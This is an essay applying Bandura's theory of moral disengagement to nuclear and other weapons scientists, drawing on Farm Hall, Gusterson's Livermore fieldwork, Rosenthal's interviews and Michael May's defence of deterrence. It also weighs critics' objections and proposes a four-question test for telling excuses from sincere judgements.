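# Moral disengagement among weapons scientists, and what a rival threat adds to it

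## Bandura's theory and the testimony of weapons scientists

Moral disengagement is the process by which people come to commit a harmful act without blaming themselves, even though their moral standards have not changed. The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura (1925–2021) named the process and described eight mechanisms that cause it. These mechanisms help to explain, as he put it in Stanford University News Service's *How people do bad things*, "how otherwise considerate people can perform reprehensible acts".

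Scientists who build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are an obvious subject for the theory because they often work for years far from any victim, and many have explained themselves in letters, memoirs or interviews. In many of these explanations, the main reason is that an enemy was building the same weapon and might have had it first. Researchers on a secret state AI project (a classified programme, run or directed by a government, to build highly capable AI) could hear the same reason from their employers. Bandura's theory doesn't settle whether building a weapon is wrong, and someone who sincerely judges a weapon necessary may use exactly the same words as someone making an excuse.

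### How self-sanctions work

Self-sanctions are the self-approval or self-blame with which people regulate their own conduct. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, describes how people monitor their conduct and its circumstances, judge it against their own standards, and then react to themselves with satisfaction or contempt. They regulate their conduct mainly by anticipating this reaction before they act. For example, a driver who scrapes a parked car on an empty street, and who believes that people should pay for what they break, leaves a note because he knows he would blame himself if he drove off.

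*Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) contrasts its view with theories in which the conscience or superego constantly oversees conduct. In its account, self-sanctions have no effect until something activates them. Roughly, a driver who scrapes someone's car will reproach himself only if he sees the scrape as wrong, as his own doing, as real damage, and as damage to somebody who did not deserve it. If he loses sight of any of these, he still believes that people should pay for damage they cause, but he does not apply that standard to this case.

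This is why Bandura thinks people with the same standards can behave decently in one setting and cruelly in another. His clearest example is military training, which turns civilians into fighters by changing their view of whether killing is right in a particular war, without altering their personalities or moral standards. Similarly, he argues that adolescents who break the law do not necessarily hold different abstract values from those who don't. A weapons designer's professed horror of war is therefore not evidence for or against moral disengagement, since the theory predicts that such horror will survive disengagement.

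Bandura also thinks the change is usually gradual. He cites a prison guard who helped at 126 executions by gas, and whose only task was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair. At first the guard thought about it after he got home, but then the thoughts would go away, "and then, at last, it was just another job".

### Four points and eight mechanisms

Bandura locates the mechanisms at four points: the conduct, the agent, the outcome and the victim.

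Three of the mechanisms change how a person sees the harmful conduct. Moral justification means presenting it as serving a worthy end. On the questionnaire that Bandura and colleagues wrote for schoolchildren, a child uses moral justification by agreeing that it is all right to fight to protect your friends. Euphemistic labeling means describing the conduct in words that hide the harm, as when somebody takes a bicycle without asking and calls it borrowing. Advantageous comparison means making the conduct look acceptable by comparing it with something worse, as when somebody says that damaging some property is no big deal when other people are beating each other up. Bandura considers these three the most powerful set because they not only remove blame but also let a person approve of himself for the harmful act. On this account, a bomb designer who is convinced that his bomb keeps the peace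 would be proud of his work.

People can also admit that an act is harmful but deny that it is theirs. Displacement of responsibility means holding an authority answerable for the harm, as when a shop assistant sells a kettle she knows is faulty and blames the manager who told her to. Diffusion of responsibility means spreading responsibility over so many people or subtasks that nobody feels it. The school questionnaire includes an example, the idea that it is unfair to blame a child who played only a small part in what a group did. Neither mechanism implies that a person is careless at work, and Bandura thinks the most effective functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no accountability for the effects of their actions.

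The only mechanism at the third point, the outcome, is distortion of consequences. It means ignoring, minimizing or disputing the harm that follows from one's work, as in the belief that teasing doesn't really hurt anyone. Bandura argues that this is easier when the suffering is out of sight and the effects are distant in place or time. Weapons research differs from most of his cases because the harm may never happen. Napalm, tobacco and executions had killed people by the time he wrote about them, but a warhead may sit in its silo until somebody dismantles it, so a designer who says his work has hurt nobody may be right.

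The last two mechanisms concern the victim. Dehumanization means denying human qualities to the people who suffer the harm; the school version is that someone obnoxious does not deserve to be treated like a human being. Attribution of blame means blaming one's own harmful act on the adversary, the victims or the circumstances, as when a thief reasons that careless owners are at fault for being robbed. Bandura notes that in a long quarrel, either side can pick out one of the other's defensive moves and present it as the original provocation.

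The eight mechanisms overlap. A scientist who says "They forced us to build it" is blaming an adversary, but is also presenting the work as self-defence, which is a moral justification. Bandura says that the mechanisms operate together in everyday life.

### From the 1986 book to the 2016 book

Bandura set out the scheme in his 1986 book *Social Foundations of Thought and Action*, as part of a general theory of how people regulate their behaviour. In 1990 he applied it to terrorism, in a chapter for Walter Reich's collection *Origins of Terrorism*, and restated it in an article for the *Journal of Social Issues*. The core of the scheme has barely changed since, and *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) still uses the 1986 diagram of the four points.

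For its first decade, the theory had no measure of self-excusing thoughts. Experimenters had shown that people punish others more harshly under certain conditions, such as when an authority accepts responsibility. Bandura and colleagues conceded that researchers had presumed, without measuring it, that these conditions worked by prompting self-excusing thoughts.

In a 1996 study, they tried to fill the gap by giving a 32-item questionnaire, with four items for each mechanism, to 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 in four schools near Rome. Pupils who accepted more of the excuses also behaved worse. Among junior high pupils, accepting the excuses correlated with delinquency at .45 by the pupils' own reports and .27 by their mothers'. Excuses that redescribed the conduct (.42) or vilified the victim (.39) correlated more strongly with delinquency than those that obscured responsibility (.19) or misrepresented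 the consequences (.21). This pattern would matter a good deal if it held for weapons scientists, because a dangerous enemy most directly affects how a person sees the conduct and its victims.

There are several reasons not to carry the study's findings over to weapons scientists. The study measured everything at one time, so the paper urges caution about cause and effect. The correlation between disengagement and anticipated guilt, the link on which the whole theory depends, was only −.18. The 32 items also formed a single statistical factor, so the study is better evidence for a general readiness to make excuses than for eight separate mechanisms. And the items are about children's misdeeds, such as fights, insults, small lies and petty theft. The four on displacement of responsibility blame friends, poor discipline and bad living conditions, and none mentions an order from someone in authority,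 so they describe little of the situation of a physicist under military direction.

The 1999 review collected the evidence on all eight mechanisms and applied the theory to business, with long passages on tobacco companies, gun manufacturers and an arms dealer. Bandura's last major statement was the 2016 book *Moral Disengagement: How People Do Harm and Live with Themselves*, which gives much more room to institutions, as the title of The Psychologist's review, *Looking at systems that produce inhumane and immoral acts* (2017), suggests. He then turned to military drones, and a critic took him to be questioning the legitimacy of drone warfare altogether. Bandura (2017), in *Moral disengagement revisited*, answered that the mechanisms have two functions in war. People engage their morality in the mission, by deciding that it is right to fight, and disengage it from the lethal practices that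 the mission requires. This distinction is useful for studying weapons scientists because it means that a cause may be just while the people serving it may still be disengaging their morality from the harm they help cause.

### The rival-threat narrative

The rival-threat narrative is the account that a hostile state is building the same weapon or system and will win unless one's own side builds it first. It is a claim about the world, which may be true, rather than a ninth mechanism of moral disengagement. A person can draw on it for several of the eight mechanisms or for none.

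The best-known instance comes from the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to *Revisiting The Crocodile Years*, which returns after forty years to a doctoral study of physicists and weapons research, most of the project's scientists worked mainly out of fear that Werner Heisenberg's team in Germany would build a bomb first. By November 1944 the American and British governments had learned from ALSOS, a secret intelligence mission, that the Germans were years behind and could not finish a bomb in time for the war. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the work went on. The narrative began as a reasonable fear and continued after the German threat had gone, although individual scientists did not necessarily know in November 1944 what the governments knew.

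Bandura describes this reasoning without using the term. People who defend violent means, he writes, compare their own injurious acts with the "actual or anticipated threats by one's adversaries" and conclude that the acts will prevent more suffering than they cause. He distrusts this calculation because estimates of a future threat depend heavily on the judgment of the person making them, and someone who already prefers the violent option tends to judge the threat as graver. That is a reason to check an estimate, but it does not show that any particular estimate was wrong.

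### Who is speaking, when, and to whom

Some of the testimony from Manhattan Project scientists dates from 1945. That July Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, circulated a petition to President Truman urging restraint in using the bomb against Japan. Edward Teller wrote to him from Los Alamos on 2 July, two weeks before the first test, explaining why he would not join the petition. In November J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, spoke to an association of the laboratory's scientists about why they had built the bomb. Other accounts came much later. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, published his explanation in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985, after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons.

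The main evidence on the Cold War laboratories is interviews with people who still worked there. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent two and a half years among the designers at Lawrence Livermore in California, and published *Nuclear Rites* in 1996. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), he had been a peace activist and became curious after debating a Livermore scientist he found he liked. His interviewees were talking to an outsider, under rules that kept them from discussing their work even at home. One wife first learned what her husband's project was when she sat in on his interview. The magazine's reviewer, who opposed the laboratory's mission, complained that Gusterson would not judge the designers. Debra Rosenthal interviewed scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, the two weapons laboratories in New Mexico, for *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990). Practitioners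 have also argued their case in print, under their own names and for a policy audience. *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (Roberts, May and colleagues, 2023), a Livermore collection, opens with an essay on the morality of deterrence by Michael May, a former director of the laboratory.

Andrei Sakharov worked on Soviet thermonuclear weapons from 1948 to 1968. He wrote much of his *Memoirs* during his internal exile in Gorky in the 1980s, when he was the country's most famous dissident, and the book was published abroad in 1990, shortly after his death. Ken Alibek was first deputy director of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that concealed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. He left for the United States in 1992 and told his story to American readers in *Biohazard* (1999), written with the journalist Stephen Handelman. By then he was working in American biodefence,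 so he had some stake in persuading readers that the danger was serious.

The South African testimony differs in that scientists gave it at public hearings while some of those involved could still be prosecuted. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, set up to investigate the abuses of the apartheid years, held the hearings in June and July 1998 on Project Coast, the apartheid military's chemical and biological weapons programme. Scientists from the programme's front companies answered questions about their work in the 1980s and early 1990s. Witnesses in that position have an obvious motive to blame their superiors, whatever they felt at the time.

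Rotblat, Sakharov and Alibek had all broken with the work before they wrote about it, and people who have changed sides may remember more doubt, or more self-deception, than they had. The scientists quoted by Gusterson and Rosenthal still worked in the laboratories, so they had reason to understate both. Teller's letter doesn't rely on later memory, but he was writing to a colleague who was trying to change his mind.

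No published study appears to have measured moral disengagement among weapons scientists with a validated scale. The doctoral research behind *Revisiting The Crocodile Years* included 73 long interviews with a fairly similar group, physicists and others who had received doctorates in 1983, but it tested whether those willing to do weapons research held a more traditional image of science. García Heras's student thesis applied Bandura's mechanisms to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki through a literature review.

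Applying the theory to weapons scientists therefore means interpreting texts. Bandura did the same in his 1999 review when he discussed Frank Terpil, an arms dealer who had supplied torture equipment to Idi Amin's Uganda. Terpil said of how his goods were used, "I don't ever want to know that", and compared himself to the employees of Dow Chemical, which had sold napalm. Bandura read these remarks as avoidance of consequences and advantageous comparison, and they are hard to read any other way. Few weapons scientists speak as plainly as Terpil. A reader can usually establish that a statement has the form of one of Bandura's mechanisms, but not whether the speaker would have blamed himself without it.

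## How to tell moral disengagement from a sincere judgement

A weapons designer who says that deterrence prevents war is offering a moral justification in Bandura's sense. He may also believe this and have good grounds for it. If so, he seems to be acting on a moral standard rather than evading one, and calling him disengaged would be a mistake.

### The objection from sincere belief

In *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, a critical review of Bandura's last book, Dahl and Waltzer (2018) argue that people who break one moral principle are often trying to honour another. One of Bandura's own examples is Alvin York, an American soldier who received the Medal of Honor for his service in the First World War. York began as a conscientious objector but came to think that God sometimes permits fighting in a war. Bandura treats this change as an example of moral justification making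 violence respectable. Dahl and Waltzer think York may simply have decided which of two principles mattered more. They add that York later criticized American involvement in the war, which is hard to explain if he had turned off his objection to killing.

Their main evidence comes from hypothetical dilemmas. Children and adults will often accept breaking one principle to uphold another, such as sacrificing one person to save five, and many who accept this sacrifice still say they feel torn about it. They haven't actually killed anyone, so they don't need an excuse. This is good evidence that people can make exceptions to a principle without deceiving themselves, but weaker evidence about weapons designers, whose salary, career and chance to work on an absorbing technical problem depend on the answer.

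In a 2006 survey on military force, Bandura and his co-authors counted it as a sign of disengagement if someone agreed that force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes. As Dahl and Waltzer point out, a person could agree because he thinks it is true, and hardly anyone would lose self-respect by saying the D-Day landings were justified. A designer who defends deterrence is making much the same claim about a threat of force, so the objection matters for deterrence too.

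In *Virtuous Violence*, the anthropologist Alan Fiske and Tage Rai go further and argue that people mostly commit violence because they feel it is morally right, as a way of putting their relationships with others in order. The Marshall Project's *Can Violence Be Virtuous* (2015) gives some of their examples, including soldiers who kill to protect their comrades and a drug boss who murders a rival to shield his dealers. If Fiske and Rai are right, many violent people have no self-blame to silence, because by their own standards holding back would have been wrong. A physicist who felt he had a duty to his country to build a bomb would fit this description.

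However, in *The prevailing wisdom*, a chapter of the same book, Fiske and Rai (2014) allow that people usually have several motives at once. They write that where a culture heavily restricts violence, a person may be able to carry out a killing he considers morally required only if his motives for peace, including his moral ones, weaken. This is close to the disengagement Bandura describes. Most weapons scientists come from such societies, so a sincere sense of duty does not rule out some disengagement.

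In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. In their 2012 essay *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity*, the social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the volunteers who continued identified with the experimenter and his scientific purpose, and willingly helped a cause they thought worthwhile. The usual account is that these volunteers had handed responsibility over to the experimenter. But volunteers tended to refuse when he gave them a flat order, which is difficult to explain if they were just obeying.

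In a weapons laboratory, this mostly weakens the claim that scientists displace responsibility onto the state, since a physicist who identifies with national defence may gladly accept responsibility for his part in it. It does less to rule out moral justification. Identifying with a cause explains why someone accepts a leader's account of what is right, but he may not have examined that account.

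Dahl and Waltzer's most damaging charge is that psychologists can't call something disengagement without first deciding that the conduct is wrong. For example, Bandura says that jurors in death penalty cases displace responsibility when they say their job is to follow the court's instructions. That assumes a view of what jurors ought to do, which no experiment could establish. Bandura also considered population growth harmful, so he accused a German minister who welcomed a rising birth rate of lending legitimacy to a harmful practice. Dahl and Waltzer suggest that "moral misengagement" would be as good a name for cases like these, where people apply their morality and reach a conclusion that the psychologist rejects.

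This is a fair criticism of how Bandura used his theory, but it doesn't refute the theory. A pacifist and a general who disagree about the bomb could still agree on whether its designer has breached his own standards, because that is a question about him. They might both accept that he once thought it wrong to threaten cities and no longer blames himself for doing so. They would still have to find out whether he stopped blaming himself because he found an excuse or because he heard a good argument.

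### How far Bandura's reply succeeds

Bandura's best answer is his distinction between engaging morality in a mission and disengaging it from the killing. By that distinction, a designer could sincerely believe in deterrence and still avoid ever thinking about what his warhead would do to a city, so his sincerity does not rule out moral disengagement.

The distinction also creates a difficulty for Bandura. Moral justification is the first of his eight mechanisms of disengagement, yet in this reply justifying a war is how people engage their morality. "We are defending ourselves" could therefore be a sign of either engagement or disengagement, and he gives no rule for telling which. Putting the victims out of mind may not always be a moral failing, either. A surgeon who thinks only about the artery in front of her is concentrating, and she would defend the operation just as firmly if she thought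 about the patient's pain. The test for a weapons designer is whether he could still endorse his work while thinking about the burned city.

Bandura's examples are ambiguous in the same way. He discusses British drone operators, whose rules forbid them to defend their own soldiers under attack if the strike might kill civilians. An operator may feel guilty whether he fires or not, and Bandura connects this with "moral injury", the lasting guilt of people who have violated their deepest convictions. But such an operator is torn between two principles, as Dahl and Waltzer say people usually are in moral life. Another operator had told Peter Lee, whose criticism Bandura was answering, that it was less disturbing to kill jihadists who murder gay men and rape Yazidi women. Bandura classed the remark as treating the enemy as subhuman. It could equally be a judgement that some people are more legitimate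 targets than others because of what they have done.

In his reply to Dahl and Waltzer, he instead complains that theories of moral reasoning neglect behaviour, and that people can enlist their moral standards "in the service of harmful activities". He had made a similar point in *Selective moral disengagement* (2002), observing that victims suffer however the perpetrators justify themselves. Both points are true, and give good reason not to take a justification at face value. But a victim suffers the same whether the person responsible made an honest mistake, found an excuse or was right, so the suffering can't show which of these is the case.

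### A passing process or a lasting tendency

Measurement may not settle the question, because researchers disagree about what they are measuring. Bandura treats moral disengagement as a process by which a particular person comes to see a particular act differently. Many researchers in business ethics instead treat it as a lasting tendency that is stronger in some people than in others across all sorts of situations. Suppose a manager demands impossible sales figures and an employee cheats. If disengagement is a process, the pressure led the employee to justify cheating to himself before he did it, whereas if it is a tendency, he was already prone to making excuses and the pressure only brought this out.

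In 2019, Newman and colleagues reviewed the research on moral disengagement at work and complained that studies measured it inconsistently. Ulf Schaefer and Onno Bouwmeester then examined 56 of the works in that review and found that 27 consistently treated disengagement as a process, 13 consistently treated it as a tendency, and 16 were ambiguous. Eight of the ambiguous works described a process but measured it with a questionnaire about people's general tendencies. Bandura objected in 2018 that disengagement is "not a character trait", although his 1996 paper had referred to children's "proneness" to it.

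A questionnaire about tendencies could show at most whether weapons scientists make excuses more readily than other people, not whether one physicist's belief in deterrence was an excuse. To detect moral disengagement in his case, a researcher would need to know how he judged the work before and after he took it up, and few archives hold evidence of both.

Schaefer and Bouwmeester also proposed a stricter definition, in which disengagement is reasoning that shifts a person from judging an act wrong towards the view that it isn't wrong, or that the person who did it isn't responsible. The definition doesn't require the act to actually be wrong, so it avoids Dahl and Waltzer's charge. But it seems to cover Alvin York, and it would also cover anybody who changed his mind about a war for good reasons.

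We also can't tell moral disengagement from a sincere judgement by asking whether the person reasoned. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill suggests in his teaching notes on *Moral Disengagement* that reasoning is probably central to moral justification. We should therefore expect carefully argued defences of the bomb both from honest thinkers and from clever people with something to excuse.

### Farm Hall and the problem of timing

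A moral reason that a scientist gives after the event may not be the reason he had at the time. The clearest example comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the Allies held ten German scientists from July 1945 to January 1946. Most of them had worked on Germany's wartime uranium research. British intelligence secretly recorded their conversations, including those of 6 August 1945, when they learned that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

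German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* shows how one man's explanation changed. Over dinner, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that "at the rate we were going, we would not have succeeded during this war". Later that evening, after the BBC had confirmed the news, he said he believed they hadn't built a bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, answered, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed." Weizsäcker then returned to the practical explanation, that they had all been convinced nobody could finish a bomb during the war. A little later he again said that they had not wanted to succeed.

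By the next day he was saying that history would record that the Germans under Hitler had developed a peaceful "engine", meaning a reactor, while the Americans and the English had made "this ghastly weapon of war". He had just been worrying about how long the German scientists would need to clear their names with their own countrymen.

Not all of Weizsäcker's colleagues accepted his moral version of events. Erich Bagge reminded him of a meeting in Berlin on 8 September 1939 where, as Bagge remembered it, somebody asked whether they ought to do such a thing and the physicist Walther Bothe stood up and said that it must be done. Weizsäcker replied that half of those present had been against it. Bagge later told another colleague that it was absurd for Weizsäcker to say he had not wanted the project to succeed, since even if that was true of him, it was not true of all of them.

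On 8 August the group agreed on a memorandum about their wartime work. It stated that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany, according to Ryan Dahn's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022). Max von Laue, who was at Farm Hall but had never worked on the project, later called the agreed account the *Lesart*, German for "reading" or "version". In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk, who had interviewed Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, brought a stronger version to a wide public, in which the Germans had conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler. In 1994 even Bagge claimed that German physicists had never discussed building a bomb during the war, which is hard to reconcile with the meeting he had described while at Farm Hall.

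None of this proves that Weizsäcker was lying. According to Physics Today, the transcripts are selective, the recordings no longer exist, and most of the conversations survive only in English translation. Some of the physicists may well have had misgivings during the war that they never put into words. Talia Weiss concludes in *Scientific blinders* that they seem to have first raised questions of right and wrong among themselves at Farm Hall. That may be too strong, since Bagge remembered someone raising the question in 1939, and Hahn said he had contemplated suicide when he first realized what his discovery could do. But both men were also speaking from memory, after Hiroshima.

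The case is unusual because these scientists had failed to build a bomb, and Weizsäcker was claiming moral credit for that failure. Most weapons scientists who look back are explaining a success. In either case, a person can put together a moral account of his conduct in a single evening and stand by it for decades, and someone who had only the later interviews could not tell when the account began.

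### A four-question test

The test below has four questions to ask about any statement in which a scientist defends his work. It is original to this reference, and nobody has validated it.

1. Does the speaker hold a standard that the work would breach? If he sees nothing wrong with threatening or killing enemy civilians, he has no self-blame to avoid, and the theory does not apply to him, however much other people may object to his views.

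2. Does the statement quiet self-blame? An excuse tends to close the matter. Somebody who has made a painful choice usually thinks he still owes something, such as an effort to make the weapon unnecessary. The absence of expressed regret proves little, though, because people defending themselves in public have reasons to hide their doubts.

3. Does the statement survive when its factual premise fails? If a physicist says he is working on a bomb only because Germany is building one, he should at least reconsider when he learns that Germany is not. If he carries on and finds another reason, then the first one was probably not what kept him at work. He may, of course, have had two good reasons from the start.

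4. Did he make the statement before or after the work? A reason on record beforehand could have guided the decision, while one that appears only afterwards may have been made to fit it. An early date does not guarantee sincerity, because on Bandura's theory people anticipate their own self-blame and can prepare an excuse in advance.

The theory doesn't apply to a speaker who fails the first question. Answers to the other three only make one reading more or less likely, and adding them up to a score would suggest a precision they don't have. None of the four questions depends on whether the work was right, so people who disagree about nuclear weapons can still use the test together. The test also allows for a speaker who is sincere but mistaken, and for one whose excuse happens to be true.

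### Applying the test to Michael May

Michael May directed Livermore from 1965 to 1971. His essay in the 2023 collection by Roberts and colleagues defends deterrence, so a follower of Bandura might immediately class it as moral justification.

May begins with the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and mentions that fire bombing had destroyed 65 other Japanese cities. May uses the comparison to show what was new about the atomic bomb, which was that one aircraft with one bomb could now destroy a city. A writer making an advantageous comparison could have used the same fact to say that the atomic bomb was no worse than what came before.

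May then explains why governments settled on deterrence instead of two alternatives. One was to ban the bomb, but the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946, which demanded international inspection and let the United States keep its own bombs until an international authority was running. The other, which some Americans wanted, was to use the American monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, by force if necessary. May thinks this idea rested on illusions. He supports his claim that deterrence was necessary with historical reasons that a reader can check. He also admits that the two sides built more than ten times as many weapons as deterrence probably required, which he attributes to domestic politics, the need to deter a conventional attack in Europe and uncertainty about how many would be enough. He does not consider whether the laboratories contributed to the excess.

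The answer to the test's first question is clearly yes. May writes that most moral principles treat human life as precious and allow people to endanger it only to safeguard survival and freedom. He then says that deterrence "holds hostage the entire population of the adversary" and leaves whole populations at the mercy of a mistake or an accident, which is the opposite of euphemistic labeling. He also insists that the enemy's security matters, if only because deterrence keeps the peace only as long as both sides can accept it.

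The second question also counts in May's favour, because he goes further than he would need to if he only wanted to feel better about his career. He says that deterrence "worked", then asks why being feasible and effective should be enough to make a policy moral. He concludes that deterrence is neither immoral nor moral in itself, but that it is "the best we can do under present circumstances" to prevent nuclear war. To have a claim to morality, he argues, it must come with active efforts towards security for both sides and a world in which nobody needs the weapons.

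The third question is harder to answer. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed one premise of Cold War deterrence, and May did revise his assessment. He blames the United States for acting as a "winner" instead of building a security arrangement that included Russia. He calls Russian objections to NATO's expansion understandable, but holds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine directly caused the present danger. His judgement therefore responds to events, but his central premise, that deterrence prevented nuclear war, is much harder to test. A nuclear war would be the clearest refutation, and every year without one seems to confirm the premise, although caution, luck or a lack of reasons to fight might explain the same peace.

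The fourth question limits what the essay can show. May published it about half a century after he stepped down as director, when he knew that the Cold War had ended without a nuclear war. In 1965 the same opinion would have depended on a prediction. He writes about governments, leaders and policies, but never about the warheads that Livermore designed while he was in charge. In Bandura's terms, he examines the mission carefully but leaves out the execution. The essay reads as a sincere judgement about deterrence, made in 2023, but only letters, notes or interviews from the 1960s could show whether he reasoned this way while he was running the laboratory.

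## Moral justification: building the weapon to prevent war

Hugh DeWitt worked as a theoretical physicist at Livermore from 1957. He never designed a weapon, and in the 1970s he became a public critic of the arms race. People often asked him why intelligent scientists did such work. He reported in *At Peace With The Bomb* (1989) that his colleagues' answer was "We work on nuclear weapons so that they will never be used". He thought most of the staff regarded this as all the justification their careers needed. Their answer has the form of a moral justification, though it may also have been an excuse.

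### From a worthy end to pride in the work

Moral justification begins when someone names a worthy goal. In a weapons laboratory, that goal is to prevent war, which everyone already accepts as worthy.

The scientist then has to connect preventing war to his own work. A physicist who calculates how evenly a plutonium core will compress isn't obviously preventing anything. But deterrence works only if leaders believe that the weapons will go off as designed, and they have to trust scientists about this. On this view, doubts about a warhead endanger the peace, so the physicist who helps make it reliable is helping to prevent war.

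Once a weapons scientist accepts that building the weapon helps prevent war, doing the work well becomes a moral matter. His self-sanctions then support the work, so he feels proud of a warhead that works and would reproach himself for a carelessly made one. In his talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson recalls a scientist who was proud because he believed he was saving millions of lives by preventing a third world war.

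Bandura's *Selective Activation and Disengagement of Moral Control* (1990) takes up nuclear deterrence as a case. It cites the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Douglas Lackey, who disagreed about deterrence although both gave great weight to its consequences. Lackey thought the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own, and Kavka doubted that it should. Deterrence is a harder case for Bandura than the tobacco industry, because careful people with no career at stake have defended it.

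In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka imagines a nation that believes it can reliably prevent an attack only by threatening nuclear retaliation. Retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill vast numbers of innocent people after the threat had failed. But if the nation sincerely intends to retaliate, the attack may never come, and then nobody dies. Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out. He also accepts the odd consequence that a good person might have to corrupt himself to form such an intention.

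If Kavka is right, a designer can be proud of a warhead and horrified at the thought of anyone firing it, without contradicting himself. But a country that relies on deterrence also needs people who could carry out the threat, so it has a use for moral disengagement even if its policy is justified.

### What Gusterson found at Livermore

Anthropologists normally follow people to work, but Gusterson had no security clearance and could enter only the laboratory's cafeteria. He started with one contact, a weapons designer whose child was an undergraduate in Gusterson's department at Stanford. As Gusterson told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, the designer asked whether he had brought a notebook and then talked about his life for three hours. The designer also gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others. Gusterson shared houses with laboratory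 employees, went to local churches, and joined the laboratory's basketball and baseball teams.

He found dozens of interviewees by having each person suggest the next, so the sample probably includes too few scientists who were privately miserable about the work or didn't want to discuss it. According to the review of *Nuclear Rites* on Danny Reviews, though, the book ends with fourteen pages of replies from nine of his subjects, including laboratory workers, church leaders and antinuclear activists.

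More of the scientists Gusterson got to know were liberals than conservatives, though he had expected to meet right-wing Republicans. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or been active in the civil rights movement. About 70 per cent of those he talked to were active Christians, mostly Catholics, Methodists, Presbyterians and Episcopalians. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* gives the figure as three-quarters, and adds that some of the Christians suffered when local churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s. These scientists had moral standards that the work might well breach, so Bandura's theory could apply to them.

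Most of the weapons scientists Gusterson spoke to did not passionately hate Communism. His first contact was an exception. He had escaped from North Korea as a young man and wanted to contribute to the struggle against Communism. The others mostly took the practical view that nuclear weapons force countries to behave themselves. When Gusterson asked whether anyone would ever use the weapons they worked on, and whether they had nightmares about nuclear war, they answered, "No, of course not."

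One weapons scientist had protested against the Vietnam War as a graduate student and finished his degree when there were few jobs in physics. He reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would actually kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. He needed a job, so this may have been an excuse, but he was also applying the standard that had made him a protester. If he remembered correctly, he reasoned this way before he became a weapons scientist.

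Another designer, whom Gusterson called Sylvia, was a Japanese-American woman whose aunt had seen the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered radiation sickness. McMaster University's *Writing Problems*, a teaching page based on Gusterson's work, quotes her as saying "I think I'm protecting children". She had joined the laboratory partly because big weapons frightened her and she wanted to see for herself what was going on. With a victim in her own family, she can't have found the justification convincing merely because she had never thought about one.

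A few evangelical designers justified their work differently. Gusterson told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in 2008 that some of them saw it as part of God's plan to dissolve the Earth in fire and bring about the Day of Judgment. For them, a nuclear war would not have meant that the work had failed. He found them the most troubling people to get to know.

### How newcomers learned the ethics of deterrence

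Gusterson thinks the laboratory strongly shapes its scientists' convictions. In a passage of *Nuclear Rites* quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization in New Mexico, he writes that it "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements" and uses them to serve deterrence.

Few recruits seem to have arrived with a mission. They said they had taken the job for the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the supercomputers. A newcomer then worked as an apprentice until he got a nuclear test of his own. Designers competed for places on the test schedule, and an elite designer might spend 18 months preparing for one explosion, working 70 or 80 hours a week towards the end. If the bomb exploded with the strength he had predicted, he knew he had understood the physics. Gusterson suspects that the designer also unconsciously convinced himself that people control these weapons.

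According to MIT Technology Review, Gusterson thinks this sense of mastery carried over to the politics, so that each test became a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence. If so, the scientists were concluding too much from their tests. A successful explosion in Nevada proves that a design works, but deterrence depends on what a frightened government will do in a crisis, which the explosion doesn't test.

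When Gusterson went to Livermore, he was afraid of the bomb and had bad dreams about it. He told Dreifus that he gradually absorbed the scientists' ease and stopped having the dreams. He had no career in weapons design to protect, so his experience suggests that daily familiarity can make a person comfortable with the bomb even without arguments for it.

Some evidence also suggests that the laboratory's influence had limits. A university professor who had trained some of these scientists told Gusterson that his kinder, gentler students were the ones who went to the weapons laboratories. Weiner (2023) finds that Americans tended to embrace nuclear threats during the Cold War even though they considered the weapons repugnant, so many recruits had probably met the argument for deterrence long before they joined. Among senior staff, selective promotion may have mattered more than persuasion,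 since DeWitt says that people who didn't share the managers' hawkish views did not rise to high positions. Interviews with people already working at the laboratories can't establish which views they already held when they arrived.

### Rosenthal and the silence about ethics

Debra Rosenthal heard much less moral reasoning at Los Alamos and Sandia. She wrote that the scientists' ethics discussions never touched their own work, which was "never a topic of conversation", and the justifications she did hear, such as "we are the good guys", struck her as platitudes. According to Kirkus Reviews, she found that people stayed in the work for the prestige of secrecy, first-rate equipment, high salaries and, only occasionally, patriotism. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, told Gusterson he thought most employees had needed a job and had never thought much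 about whether the work was moral.

They also differ on religion. University of California Press, which published *Nuclear Rites*, says that many of Gusterson's scientists were Christians who were "deeply convinced of the morality of their work". In the extracts from Rosenthal's book collected in Los Alamos Study Group's *Community Life*, even the atheists go to church, and she suspects they are mostly bored. The difference may be partly because Rosenthal was openly critical of the scientists, while Gusterson tried hard to see the work as they did.

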